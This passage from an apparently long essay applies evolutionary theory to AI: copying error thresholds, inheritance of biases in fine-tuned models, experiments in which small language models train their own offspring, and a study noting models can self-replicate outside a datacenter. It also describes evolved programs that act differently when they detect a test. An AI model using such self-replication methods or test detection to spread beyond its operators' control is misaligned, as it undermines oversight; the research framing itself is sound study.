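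| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | Nothing measurable |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 0.04% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99% | 46% |

DNA easily meets this standard. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* puts its error rate at about one in 100 million per base per generation, so a gene of 1,000 bases has a 99% chance of staying unchanged for 768 generations. Stronger selection can work with less accurate copying. A variant that doubles its carriers' reproduction can become common in about 20 generations, and at r = 0.99, 82% of a difference remains after 20 generations.

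These figures apply to traits that vary by degree. Other traits, such as a particular instruction in a prompt, are either present or absent, and selection can then replace carriers lost through copying errors. If carriers have an advantage s and a fraction m of their offspring lose the trait, the trait persists when (1 + s)(1 − m) is greater than 1. With a 3% advantage, m has to be below about 2.9%. The favoured trait in the earlier example was disappearing because m was 10%.

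### The error threshold

This condition is harder to meet when success depends on many things at once. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the consequences for self-copying molecules in 1971. Suppose the inherited material has L units, and copying gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance of an exact copy is (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). If the best sequence leaves σ times as many offspring as its average rival, its exact copies outgrow the rivals only when σe^(−uL) is greater than 1. The maximum length is therefore about

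L = ln(σ)/u

Beyond this length, copying errors turn the best sequence into inferior ones faster than selection can multiply it, so the best sequence disappears even though nothing in the population is fitter.

Suppose agents rewrite their notes for their successors, with a 1% chance of garbling each instruction. Selection can then preserve at most about 69 essential instructions in notes that double an agent's reproduction, and only about three in notes that give a 3% advantage. Better copying raises this limit more than a bigger advantage does, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the advantage. Raising the advantage from twofold to fourfold doubles the limit, while cutting the error rate by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten.

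The limit hardly matters for duplicated weight files. If copying got one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, selection could maintain a file of about 3.7 terabytes with even a 3% advantage, and a checksum would catch nearly all of the remaining errors. The limit matters much more for anything that agents rewrite, summarise or retrain.

L counts only the units in which an error matters. Eigen's simple version also assumes that all inferior sequences have the same fitness, and it ignores the small chance that a second error repairs the first. If errors kill the offspring, there are no inferior relatives to compete with, and a lineage only has to leave more than one exact copy per parent. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), 43 of 60 offspring in one lineage were exact copies and all the errors were lethal, so it needed about 1.4 offspring per model to keep going.

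### Narrow peaks

Harris gives a formula for traits that vary by degree. Fitness is highest at one combination of d traits and falls away from it along a bell curve, and copying shifts each trait by a small random amount. Let ν be the square of the typical shift divided by the square of the peak's width. The population's long-run growth per generation is then

λ = f_max × (2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

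where f_max is the fitness at the very top. With ν = 0.01, the typical shift is a tenth of the peak's width, which sounds harmless. But growth falls to about 61% of its peak value with 10 traits and to 0.7% with 100.

This is partly because small errors build up over several generations before selection removes them. In this example, the population ends up spread around the peak with a standard deviation of about 32% of the peak's width, three times the shift from a single copying.

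When ν is small, the formula is close to f_max × e^(−d√ν/2), so the loss of growth depends on the number of traits (d) multiplied by the typical copying error as a fraction of the peak's width (√ν). With 10 traits, growth stays at 61% of its maximum if the typical error is 10% of the peak's width, but with 100 traits the error has to be 1% for the same result.

A population on a lower but broader fitness peak can therefore outgrow one on a higher, narrower peak, which Harris calls "survival of the flattest". Suppose one design has a maximum fitness of 10 with ν = 0.01, and another has a maximum of 5 but a peak ten times as wide. With 10 traits, the first population multiplies by 6.1 per generation and the second by 4.8. With 20 traits, the second grows faster, multiplying by 4.5 while the first multiplies by 3.7. Harris cites experiments on viruses that support the prediction.

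By the same reasoning, a finely tuned agent could lose to a cruder one that still works after careless retraining. Harris doesn't apply the formula to self-designing AI, because the formula assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. It may better describe the side effects of fine-tuning on traits that nobody is monitoring, though those effects could also tend in one direction.

### Why copying can be too accurate

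Blind variation comes from copying errors. If every copy is exact, selection can act only on the variants that already exist, and it stops once only one is left.

In this example, which shows both limits together, 1,000 agents pass on notes with 100 essential instructions, and a good set of notes doubles an agent's reproduction. One error in 1,000 improves the notes and gives a further 1% advantage. The last column uses the earlier formula to calculate the wait for an improvement that will spread. It excludes improvements in notes already spoiled by other errors.

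| Chance of garbling each instruction | Exact copies | Share of agents with good notes | Wait for an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Falls to zero | Good notes are lost first |
| 0.1% | 90% | 81% | About 500 generations |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.98% | About 500,000 generations |
| Zero | 100% | 100% | Forever |

Selection tends to push populations down this table. Most errors are harmful, so a lineage that copies more accurately loses fewer offspring. If a small fraction U of offspring carry a fatal error, halving the error rate gives an advantage of about U/2. This advantage shrinks as copying improves, and in organisms the error rate stops falling before it reaches zero. Greater accuracy takes time and energy, and once U/2 multiplied by the effective population size falls below about 1, random drift outweighs selection for further improvement. The geneticist Michael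 Lynch calls this second limit the drift barrier. It lies at about one faulty offspring in 500 for an effective population of 1,000, and about one in 500,000 for a million.

Digital copying has no such lower limit on errors. Copies are normally exact, checking them takes almost no effort, and an operator can go from rare errors to none in one step. Some self-copying language models have ended up with their mutations switched off. Harris's locked copies, which take over because they lose no offspring to bad designs, are an idealised case of the same process.

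Selection doesn't always favour accurate copying. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, six of twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates within 50,000 generations. A gene that causes more mutations can spread along with a useful mutation it helped to produce, as long as the two stay in the same genome. Agents that experiment more than others could spread the same way if they write their discoveries into whatever their copies inherit.

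The Foresight Institute's proposal to encrypt nanodevices' instructions as a safeguard relies on this upper limit on copying fidelity, as do checksums on weight files. Yudkowsky explains the effect with the Price equation, in which the change in a trait's average depends on the trait's covariance with reproduction, not its correlation. Even if a trait predicts reproduction perfectly, selection can hardly change its average when its values range only from 50.0001 to 50.0009.

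The earlier example of a million instances of one weight file showed that accurate copying doesn't guarantee heritability. Traits can also be heritable when copying is inaccurate. Practically every fine-tuned model differs from its parent, so copy fidelity is about zero, but the models' traits could still be highly heritable if unusual parents tend to have offspring that are unusual in the same way.

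### What fine-tuned models keep

*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a fine-tuned model gets from its parent: knowledge, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), cultural defaults, any memorised data or hidden backdoors, and licence terms. It is harder to say how much of the parent's distinctive behaviour survives.

The largest study of model families can't show how faithfully behaviour is copied, because it tracked changes in models' labels and documentation rather than in what they do. Laufer and colleagues found that the task label changed in 23% of parent–child pairs on Hugging Face, and that a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. If every generation had an independent 23% chance of changing the task label, only 7% of lineages would keep the original label throughout ten generations, and some family trees on Hugging Face are nearly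 40 generations deep.

Experiments on behaviour suggest that a fine-tuned model's biases depend more on its parent, the base model, than on its instruction data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own instruction data and the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to anchor on an irrelevant number. The models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data, with scores of 0.10 and 0.03 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping.

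Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Chance in training also mattered. Itzhak and colleagues averaged the bias patterns from their three seeds and compared the result with the original fine-tuned model's pattern. The correlation was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Part of the mismatch may be because they used less data for T5 and, for both models, a training method that needed fewer computing resources. The grouping by base model also appeared in Llama and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

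Values can persist in a similar way. Developers use reward models to score answers while training another model, and usually build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human preferences. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built from Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

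Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. The difference in values narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built from a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others after that much training. This suggests that r depends on how much retraining happens in each generation, not only on the trait. A lineage of lightly modified models could therefore preserve a value that heavier retraining would mostly erase.

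Some behaviour comes mainly from the retraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, while tuned models often do. The tuning amplified a faint internal pattern three- to fivefold. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that different preference-training algorithms produced different values even when the preference data stayed the same.

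### Distillation and merging

In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The student can pick up traits that don't appear in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it write number sequences. A student trained only on those numbers may then name cats as its favourite animal. Subliminal learning looks like a powerful way for models to inherit traits.

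But the channel is unreliable, as Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA trains a small adapter and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Transmission was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 98% of the time under the prompt used in its training and only 1% of the time under another.

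A trait that passes on completely in one setting and not at all in another has no single heritability. Selection could act on it as long as every generation used the same training set-up and prompt, but changing either could undo the accumulated effect at once.

Developers often merge models by averaging their weights. Gilestro compares this with blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would halve a rare advantage at every cross. If only one of N merged models has learned something, averaging shrinks that change to 1/N of its size. After ten rounds of merging with models that lack it, less than a thousandth of the change remains. If parents pair at random, blending also halves the variance in each generation, so merging can both copy traits too poorly and leave too little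 variation for selection.

Keeping the specialists separate avoids the dilution. On hard tasks, a system that sent each question to the right specialist scored 50%, while the averaged model scored 41%, no better than the best single specialist. The choice of merging partner also matters. In the six-generation experiment, lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations back ended at 66% accuracy, compared with 27% for lineages that had to merge with a contemporary.

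Lineages that never merged kept their earliest skill for all six generations, and their accuracy on it rose from 85% to 88%. This is the best evidence here of resemblance over more than one generation. However, the skill lasted partly because Gilestro included 150 examples of older skills in every generation's training, alongside 300 of the new one. A trait without such rehearsal might fade much faster.

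### Do these results give a heritability?

None of these studies reports heritability in the technical sense, which would require a parent–offspring slope based on many different parents. Similarity between a parent and its child isn't enough, because unrelated models may be just as similar.

The closest estimate of heritability comes from comparing families. If the offspring of different parents go through the same range of training, the share of variation between families estimates how much of the variation is inherited. One of Itzhak and colleagues' grouping scores is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. Converting this ratio to a share of the total variation and correcting for chance gives roughly 0.2 for models grouped by base model and 0.1 for models grouped by instruction data.

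I wouldn't use 0.2 as a general value of h². It rests on two families, which the researchers chose because their biases differed, and that raises the estimate. It also averages over 32 biases, some of which may be much more heritable than others. In earlier work, Christian and several of the same colleagues found that the choice between Gemma and Llama could explain 27% of the variation in how differently pairs of reward models ranked words. That figure also rests on two families, so we can infer little from it about a wider population of parents.

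A parent model's behaviour may not predict the traits that its offspring share. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgement, the OLMo and T5 base models showed practically no bias, scoring 0.04 and −0.03. Their original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, and most of the models fine-tuned with swapped instruction data were biased in the same direction as the original version of the same base model. Because the base models hardly showed the tendency they passed on, putting their scores into the breeder's equation would not have predicted how their offspring differed.

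With around 100 parents, a parent–offspring slope would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to tell a weakly inherited trait from a strongly inherited one. Hugging Face has far more families than that, but researchers would have to test the models' behaviour instead of comparing their labels, and they would have to randomise the fine-tuning. Developers tend to modify the same parent in similar ways, which would make its offspring resemble one another even if they had inherited nothing distinctive from it.

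## Experiments with language models that copy themselves

Studies of fine-tuned models show which traits survive retraining, but not whether selection can produce new adaptations from them. Arend Hintze of Dalarna University tested this directly by breeding small language models and counting their offspring. The experiments in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) cover several ways a model could reproduce, which differ in what the offspring inherit and where new variation comes from.

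Copying its weight file is the least resource-intensive way for a language model to reproduce. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that stronger models can already do this in simplified tests. Because these copies are exact, Hintze focused on ways of reproducing that allow errors.

### A program that trains its own offspring

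A language model normally can't read its own weights. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could reproduce anyway. It needs a description of itself that it uses twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as text to copy into it. In Hintze's version the description is a short Python program, the genome, and each generation has four steps:

- The parent model emits the genome in response to a fixed phrase.
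- A sealed-off environment, "the box", runs the genome as a program, which creates a new, untrained model.
- The program trains the new model to reproduce the text of the genome.
- The box gives the new model the same phrase, and whatever text comes out is the genome of the next generation.

Mutations arise in the last step, when the model samples each character from its learned probabilities. A model that has memorised the genome well nearly always picks the right character, but occasionally it picks a wrong one, and the next model trains on the altered text. The box never edits a genome or determines what an offspring will be. It also prevents offspring from copying the parent's weights, so they inherit only through the genome.

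The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes (roughly, characters) and a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring from each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. This implies an error rate of about 2 in 10,000 per byte if errors are independent. None of the 17 faulty copies could reproduce. One of them saved its trained model under a misspelt name, so the box couldn't find it.

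Every mutation to this ancestor was lethal, so it couldn't be used to test whether offspring inherit mutations. Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores but the model still has to copy. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the genomes and the code for the box under Hintze's direction, so the replicators didn't arise spontaneously. Hintze also described the box to other models and asked them for a genome. Five of nine flagship models wrote one that worked for at least two generations, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Hintze ran 18 models locally, most of them smaller, and none succeeded.

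### A population on a fixed budget

To see selection, Hintze needed a replicator that could improve and mutations that didn't kill it. Hintze deliberately made the second ancestor bad at copying, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. It also carried 48 "genes", comment lines containing small arithmetic sums that together set the size of the model and how it trains. A damaged gene changes one of these settings but can't break the program.

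In the main experiment, 100 organisms each received a budget B of 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. An organism spent C of this on its own training and R, or 1 trillion, on each offspring, so it could produce

k = (B − C)/R

offspring, rounded down. The ancestor's training cost 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 organisms at random, including offspring that couldn't develop into a working model. Organisms could therefore succeed only by copying themselves more accurately or more cheaply.

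The ancestor left about 1.3 exact copies among its 24 offspring, and only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable in generations 1 to 3. By generation 16, exact copying had risen to 92% and 88 organisms were viable. The error rate per byte had fallen about 35-fold.

Two mutations account for the improvement, and both appeared during the bottleneck, in generations 2 and 3. Each deleted a line break, which fused two genes into one unreadable line and switched both genes off. The first mutation made the model slightly wider, and its carrier left 12 exact copies among 21 offspring. The second mainly raised the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and its carrier left 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. Every viable organism in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

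If only exact copies count, the selection coefficient was about 8 for the first mutation and 0.75 for the second. With about ten viable organisms, Ne × s was roughly 80 and 7.5, so selection could outweigh chance even in such a small population. But this was a single run, and Hintze had designed the ancestor to be easy to improve.

An earlier run shows how much the outcome depends on the criterion for selecting parents. Hintze drew parents in proportion to how little compute they used in training, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant with ruined genes hardly trained its model, so it used very little compute and took 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later. A company that copies whichever agent is cheapest to run could make the same mistake, although it would normally have old versions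 to go back to.

### Content that selection ignores

Real genomes also carry material that doesn't affect reproduction. Hintze used single lineages because large populations were too expensive to follow for hundreds of generations. At each step, several offspring competed, and one always replaced the parent.

In one lineage, the genome carried a controller for a simple game in which an agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot, so it needs memory to tell the blocks apart. The controller was a string of 64 letters, and the box scored it on 80 trials. The ancestor's controller got 47.5% of them right. After eight steps, the lineage had passed 77.5%, the highest score possible without memory. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics card, its controller got all 80 trials right.

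This worked because the designers had directed the mutations to the controller. The ancestor trained its offspring on several versions of the genome that differed only in the controller, so each new controller differed from its parent's in about four letters. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent everywhere else. The language model gave the search no clear advantage, since a simple program that directly mutated the letters improved at about the same pace. The selection was also a form of breeding, because the box scored each controller and the best-scoring viable offspring continued the line.

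Two other lineages carried content that was not selected for. One had an abridged short story in its comments, and selection favoured copying accurately with little computation. The computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the model lost its attention layer, the component that relates parts of a text to each other. The model could still copy its genome by storing which character belongs at which position. The story lost its title and, in two deletions, about 40% of its length.

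The third lineage carried 100 general-knowledge questions with answers, and its ancestor could answer them all. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model could answer 84 of the questions. About 0.1% of the intact lines mutated per step, and at that rate half of the lines would have changed after about 690 steps.

A larger population wouldn't have protected the facts if the changes were truly neutral. The number of new neutral changes per generation is proportional to the population size N, but each has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population, so they accumulate at the same rate whatever N is. Likewise, a larger population wouldn't protect a value that has no effect on how often an agent gets copied.

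Even the copying machinery changed where selection didn't preserve it. In the game lineage, the resources needed to make a copy didn't affect selection, and an early mutation doubled them in most organisms. At step 97, the code that generated new controllers mutated and could no longer produce three of its twelve letters.

### Weights as the inherited material

Training a new model in every generation is expensive, so Hintze tried a replicator that passes on its weights with small random changes. The model outputs a program that loads the model's weights, alters a few and saves the result as the child. A misspelling in the program can ruin that attempt at reproduction, but it isn't passed on, because the child inherits only the weights.

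The organisms had 10,761 weights each, and their programs also carried a controller for the block game. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. An organism gained a 20% advantage for each extra trial its controller handled correctly. With 100 organisms, Ne × s could be around 20, so chance alone doesn't explain what happened.

| Chance of changing each weight | Average changes per child | Viable organisms at the end | Average accuracy at the end | Best population at any time |
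|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | Most populations extinct | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

The ancestor's accuracy was 50%, so the populations adapted a little and then stalled. None of the 400 did better than a controller without memory can.

At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, typically after about 1,300 generations. Another 12 died out at the second-highest rate. Harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them, which geneticists call mutational meltdown. About 70% of the emitted text was the code for reproducing, so most mutations that had any visible effect damaged that code. In the game lineage, by contrast, nearly all the variation was in the controller.

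Twelve more populations at the highest rate stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had inserted a comment sign into the line of code that changes the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of that line. Children were then exact copies, and these non-mutators took over, as Harris's locked copies did.

The advantage of switching mutation off depends on how many children would otherwise change. About two in three children had at least one altered weight at the highest mutation rate, compared with about 3% at the lowest. At the lowest rate, a non-mutator's advantage could therefore be no more than about 3%, and mutations that switch mutation off would appear about 33 times less often than at the highest. This may be why Hintze reports frozen populations only at the highest rate.

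Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by giving a fitness of zero to every child that was identical to its parent. This rule required children to change but didn't make the changes useful. All 80 populations in that test died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

### Teaching a real model's child

The models so far had learned almost nothing except their own genomes. For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text), far too many to put in a genome, so the child had to learn from its parent.

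The parent produced text without any prompt, and a child with random initial weights learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child also trained on a genome with instructions for repeating the process. The model was too weak to write such a genome, so Hintze had first fine-tuned it to output one.

After 2 billion tokens of training, 11 of 16 genomes that the child emitted were exact copies and two more were viable. The genome was eight times as long as the first ancestor's, so its error rate per byte was about one-seventh as high.

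The parent's knowledge was copied much less well. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the child recovered 36% of the parent's margin over chance. The next table compares parent and child on two other kinds of test.

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks passed | 64% | 14% |
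| Attempts at hard programming tasks passed | 34% | 0% |

The child was more likely to lose knowledge about which the parent was less confident. It correctly answered half of the questions on which the parent was most confident, but only a quarter of the others that the parent got right. Gilestro's model of drift also predicts that rare knowledge disappears first. In the simplest form of that model, a child learns only from samples, whereas Hintze's child saw the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, so some of its losses probably came from too little training.

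More training would help, but it isn't clear by how much. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line, which would keep rising, fits the data equally well. The test also covered essentially one generation. Hintze trained a grandchild on only 100 million tokens, and it had no viable offspring. A first-generation child with the same amount of training also had none, so the failure doesn't show that a second generation is harder than the first.

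Gilestro ran a longer experiment on an image generator. When the generator retrained only on its own output, it went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. When real images made up about 10% of the training data, it kept all thirty. A lineage of self-teaching language models might avoid some of the losses in Hintze's experiment if it could find human text to add to its training data.

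Training time is a more immediate obstacle. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two thirds of its parent's factual knowledge and take 10 to 16 days to make. A single generation of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 5090).

Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies is currently infeasible. This is convincing for a hobbyist but less so for a company, which could train 100 children in parallel for roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per generation, at the rental prices Hintze cites for a faster data-centre chip. A better reason to doubt that anyone will do this is that the children would be worse than a free copy of the parent.

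No current model can both be trained with little compute and design a replicator. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, so each token of training would take about 45 times as much compute.

### Earlier networks and random programs

Neural networks that copied their own genomes had already evolved in Shvartzman and Ram's (2024) *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, which followed 1,000 of them for 6,000 generations. A separate network translated each 100-bit genome into code for a network's layers and training settings. Each network then learned to copy genomes and recognise handwritten digits. Networks that recognised digits more accurately had more offspring, and copying errors were the mutations. As in most of Hintze's experiments, the offspring had to learn their weights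 from scratch.

Here too, selection improved copying. The average number of errors per genome fell from between 2 and 7 to 0.04, so about 96% of copies were exact. Some errors remained, and since each network had limited capacity for its two tasks, copying more accurately could make it slightly worse at recognizing digits.

Too many copying errors can outweigh a gain in performance. One mutation moved a layer from copying to digit recognition, which raised recognition accuracy from 93% to 96% but caused 5.5 errors per copy. Only 6% of the offspring were viable, compared with more than 99% before. Fitness is accuracy multiplied by the share of viable offspring, so it fell by about 94%.

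Twenty-four mutations reached fixation. Eight of them had no effect on the code, and Shvartzman and Ram attribute most of these to hitchhiking with useful mutations in the same genome. Another mutation spread even though its carriers were 1.2% less fit than average when it appeared. By Kimura's formula, it would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of spreading alone in a population of 1,000, so other mutations almost certainly helped it spread.

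Lethal mutations also became rarer during the experiment, as the population moved towards genomes that tolerate errors. The population had some of this tolerance from the start, because the researchers had trained the translating network to cope with small errors, so most mutations changed the code slightly or not at all. Every observed mutation was fatal in Hintze's first ancestor, which had no such buffer.

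Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also removed the designed ancestor in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled a grid with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. Pairs of programs ran as one joint program, which could overwrite either half. No built-in rule copied programs, so a program could spread only if its own instructions happened to copy it. They also tested whether each program could evaluate a polynomial such as n² + n, and passing made it up to about three times as likely to get a chance to interact.

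Self-copying programs emerged reliably. The first kind needed all 32 bytes to copy itself, so as it spread, the number of solved tasks fell. A second kind copied itself with only a few bytes and replaced the first. The second kind survived mutations better and left bytes free for solving the task. When the researchers disabled the instruction it relied on, a more complicated copier evolved, but much more slowly.

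A larger population didn't guarantee better solutions. When all 524,288 programs worked on one task at a time, they solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. When the researchers divided the same number of programs among the 32 tasks and let 5% of pairings draw a partner from the whole population, simple solutions became starting points for harder ones. Without exchange between the groups, the programs evolved no polynomials beyond the simplest class.

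Cicala and colleagues penalized long running times during the test but not during reproduction. The test usually supplied a non-zero input, while reproduction always supplied zero. In some runs, a minority of programs used this difference to stop early only during the test. They still computed the right answers, so this wasn't cheating, but it shows that selection can produce programs that respond to a cue distinguishing a test from normal operation, without any understanding of what a test is.

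Because operators usually copy AI agents, a comparison between self-copying and built-in copying is especially relevant. When the system made exact copies and a separate process added mutations, over 96% of runs solved the average quadratic task, compared with about 50–60% when programs had to copy themselves. For cubic tasks, the figures were 21–31% and 4–7%. Built-in copying made no errors and left all 32 bytes free for the task, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Still, programs can evolve useful behaviour without being able to copy themselves, and having to maintain that ability can make useful behaviour less likely to evolve.

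### From ten thousand weights to billions

Experiments with tiny models show that a language model can inherit mutations and improve through selection, and that one with under 11,000 weights can turn its own mutations off. These experiments are much less informative about how often useful mutations occur in large models, because pretraining seems to change the rate.

Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that small random changes to the weights of large pretrained models often improve performance on a particular task. Such improvements are extremely rare in untrained models and become more common as pretraining increases. Hintze's organisms had trained only on their own program text, so their failure to adapt through random weight changes may not apply to large pretrained models.

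However, the changes that helped most with one task made the models worse at others, which would be a serious problem if the same weights also had to produce a working copying program. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per noise level. It found variants of 12 of the 18 models that did better on a set of school mathematics problems, but no variant of any model that improved on the three behaviours that depended on the narrowest range of weights.

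Researchers also disagree about what the random changes do. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the model's scores for possible next tokens. This matched, and sometimes exceeded, the gains from random weight changes. Selection could still favour such a bias if copies inherited it. But if the changes mainly affect which of its existing answers a model chooses, many rounds of them might not produce a new ability.

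Random weight changes can be useful when an outside program manages them. In evolution strategies, the program makes many slightly altered versions of a model, scores them, and combines the changes into one new model, with changes from higher-scoring versions counting more. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that they needed only 30 versions per round, although researchers had long assumed it would take thousands. Pretraining, which starts from an untrained model, is harder, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it requires large populations.

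These results make it more plausible that a modest number of variants could improve a large model. But the variants in evolution strategies don't start competing lineages, because the program merges them after every round. They also don't have to reproduce, so a variant with a change that would destroy a self-copying organism only gets a low score.

Hintze suggests a way to avoid both the effort of teaching and the fragility of mutated weights, but hasn't tested it. A model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on a collection of texts that it inherited from its parent and altered slightly. Variation would come from the texts, and the child would start with everything its parent had learned. Researchers have already built parts of this, including models that generate their own fine-tuning data, but Hintze knows of no system in which the texts are inherited, mutated and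 selected.

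## How quickly generations must follow one another

A generation of Hintze's models could last less than a minute or more than a week, depending on how much the child had to learn. Whether either pace is fast enough for selection depends on how many generations a useful variant takes to spread and how long it stays useful.

### How long a variant takes to spread

Geneticists call the spread of a favoured variant through a whole population a sweep. Suppose carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. In a population of N, a new variant starts with a ratio of about 1/N, and when only one non-carrier remains the ratio is about N. It has to grow by a factor of N², which takes 2 ln N/ln(1 + s) generations. For small s, ln(1 + s) is almost the same as s, so a sweep takes about

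T = (2/s) ln N generations

Yudkowsky uses this formula in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, it gives the 768 generations mentioned earlier. Raising N to 500,000 increases the time only to 875 generations, so population size has little effect, whereas halving the advantage doubles the time.

The table shows how long sweeps through a population of 10,000 take in calendar time. The last two rows use ln(1 + s) because the approximation is poor for large advantages.

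| Advantage | Generations | One hour each | One day each | Two months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,842 | 77 days | 5 years | 307 years |
| 5% | 368 | 15 days | 1 year | 61 years |
| 50% | 45 | 2 days | 6 weeks | 8 years |
| 100% | 27 | 1 day | 4 weeks | 4 years |

These times are too long for variants that succeed, because the few that survive their first generations have usually spread unusually fast at first by chance. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) uses a formula for fruit flies that allows for this. Adapted to files, which carry one copy of everything, the formula gives about 280 generations for the 5% advantage instead of 368.

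A gene spreads only through the reproduction of its carriers. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a profitable business, which can attract investors and imitators. An operator who notices that one agent is better can likewise install it on every machine at once. The sweep formula applies where nobody does this, because no one controls the whole population or no one is measuring the trait.

### Sorting and building

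A sweep only changes how common an existing variant is. A variant that is already fairly common can spread through much of the population without a full sweep. A variant with a 5% advantage takes 92 generations to go from 1% of the population to half, or about four days if each generation lasts an hour. The law-breaking agents that Hendrycks describes could spread in this way.

Building a complex adaptation takes longer because later parts depend on earlier ones. In Yudkowsky's example, variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of variant A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. Once everyone carries A, the chance is 10%. Ten such steps, one after another, would take about 3,700 generations in a population of 10,000. That is five months if each generation takes one hour, or 614 years if each takes two months.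 These figures exclude the wait for each new variant to appear.

However, the steps can overlap. If agents copy whole files, a B that arises in a carrier of A stays with A and has its full advantage from the start. Stephan analyses a case with 20,000 individuals in which A gives an advantage of 10% and B adds 20%. By the sweep formula, the two would take about 300 generations if they spread one after the other. But if B arises in a carrier when A has reached only 0.7% of the population, the pair takes over about 105 generations later, roughly 150 after A first appeared. B is unlikely to arise in a carrier while carriers are so rare, unless useful changes are common.

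Useful mutations are common enough in bacteria that a lineage can gain a second before the first has spread through the whole population. In *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) simulated populations with realistic mutation rates and found that the winning lineage usually picked up a second useful mutation before its rivals had died out. In more than 10% of runs it had three or more, and in one run it had seven. Multiplying the number of improvements by the time one takes to spread can therefore greatly overestimate how long it takes to accumulate them.

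### What tens of thousands of generations achieved

The best evidence on building adaptations comes from Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, which began in 1988 with twelve populations. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. Each population grows a hundredfold, to about 500 million cells, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. By 2024 the experiment had passed 75,000 generations.

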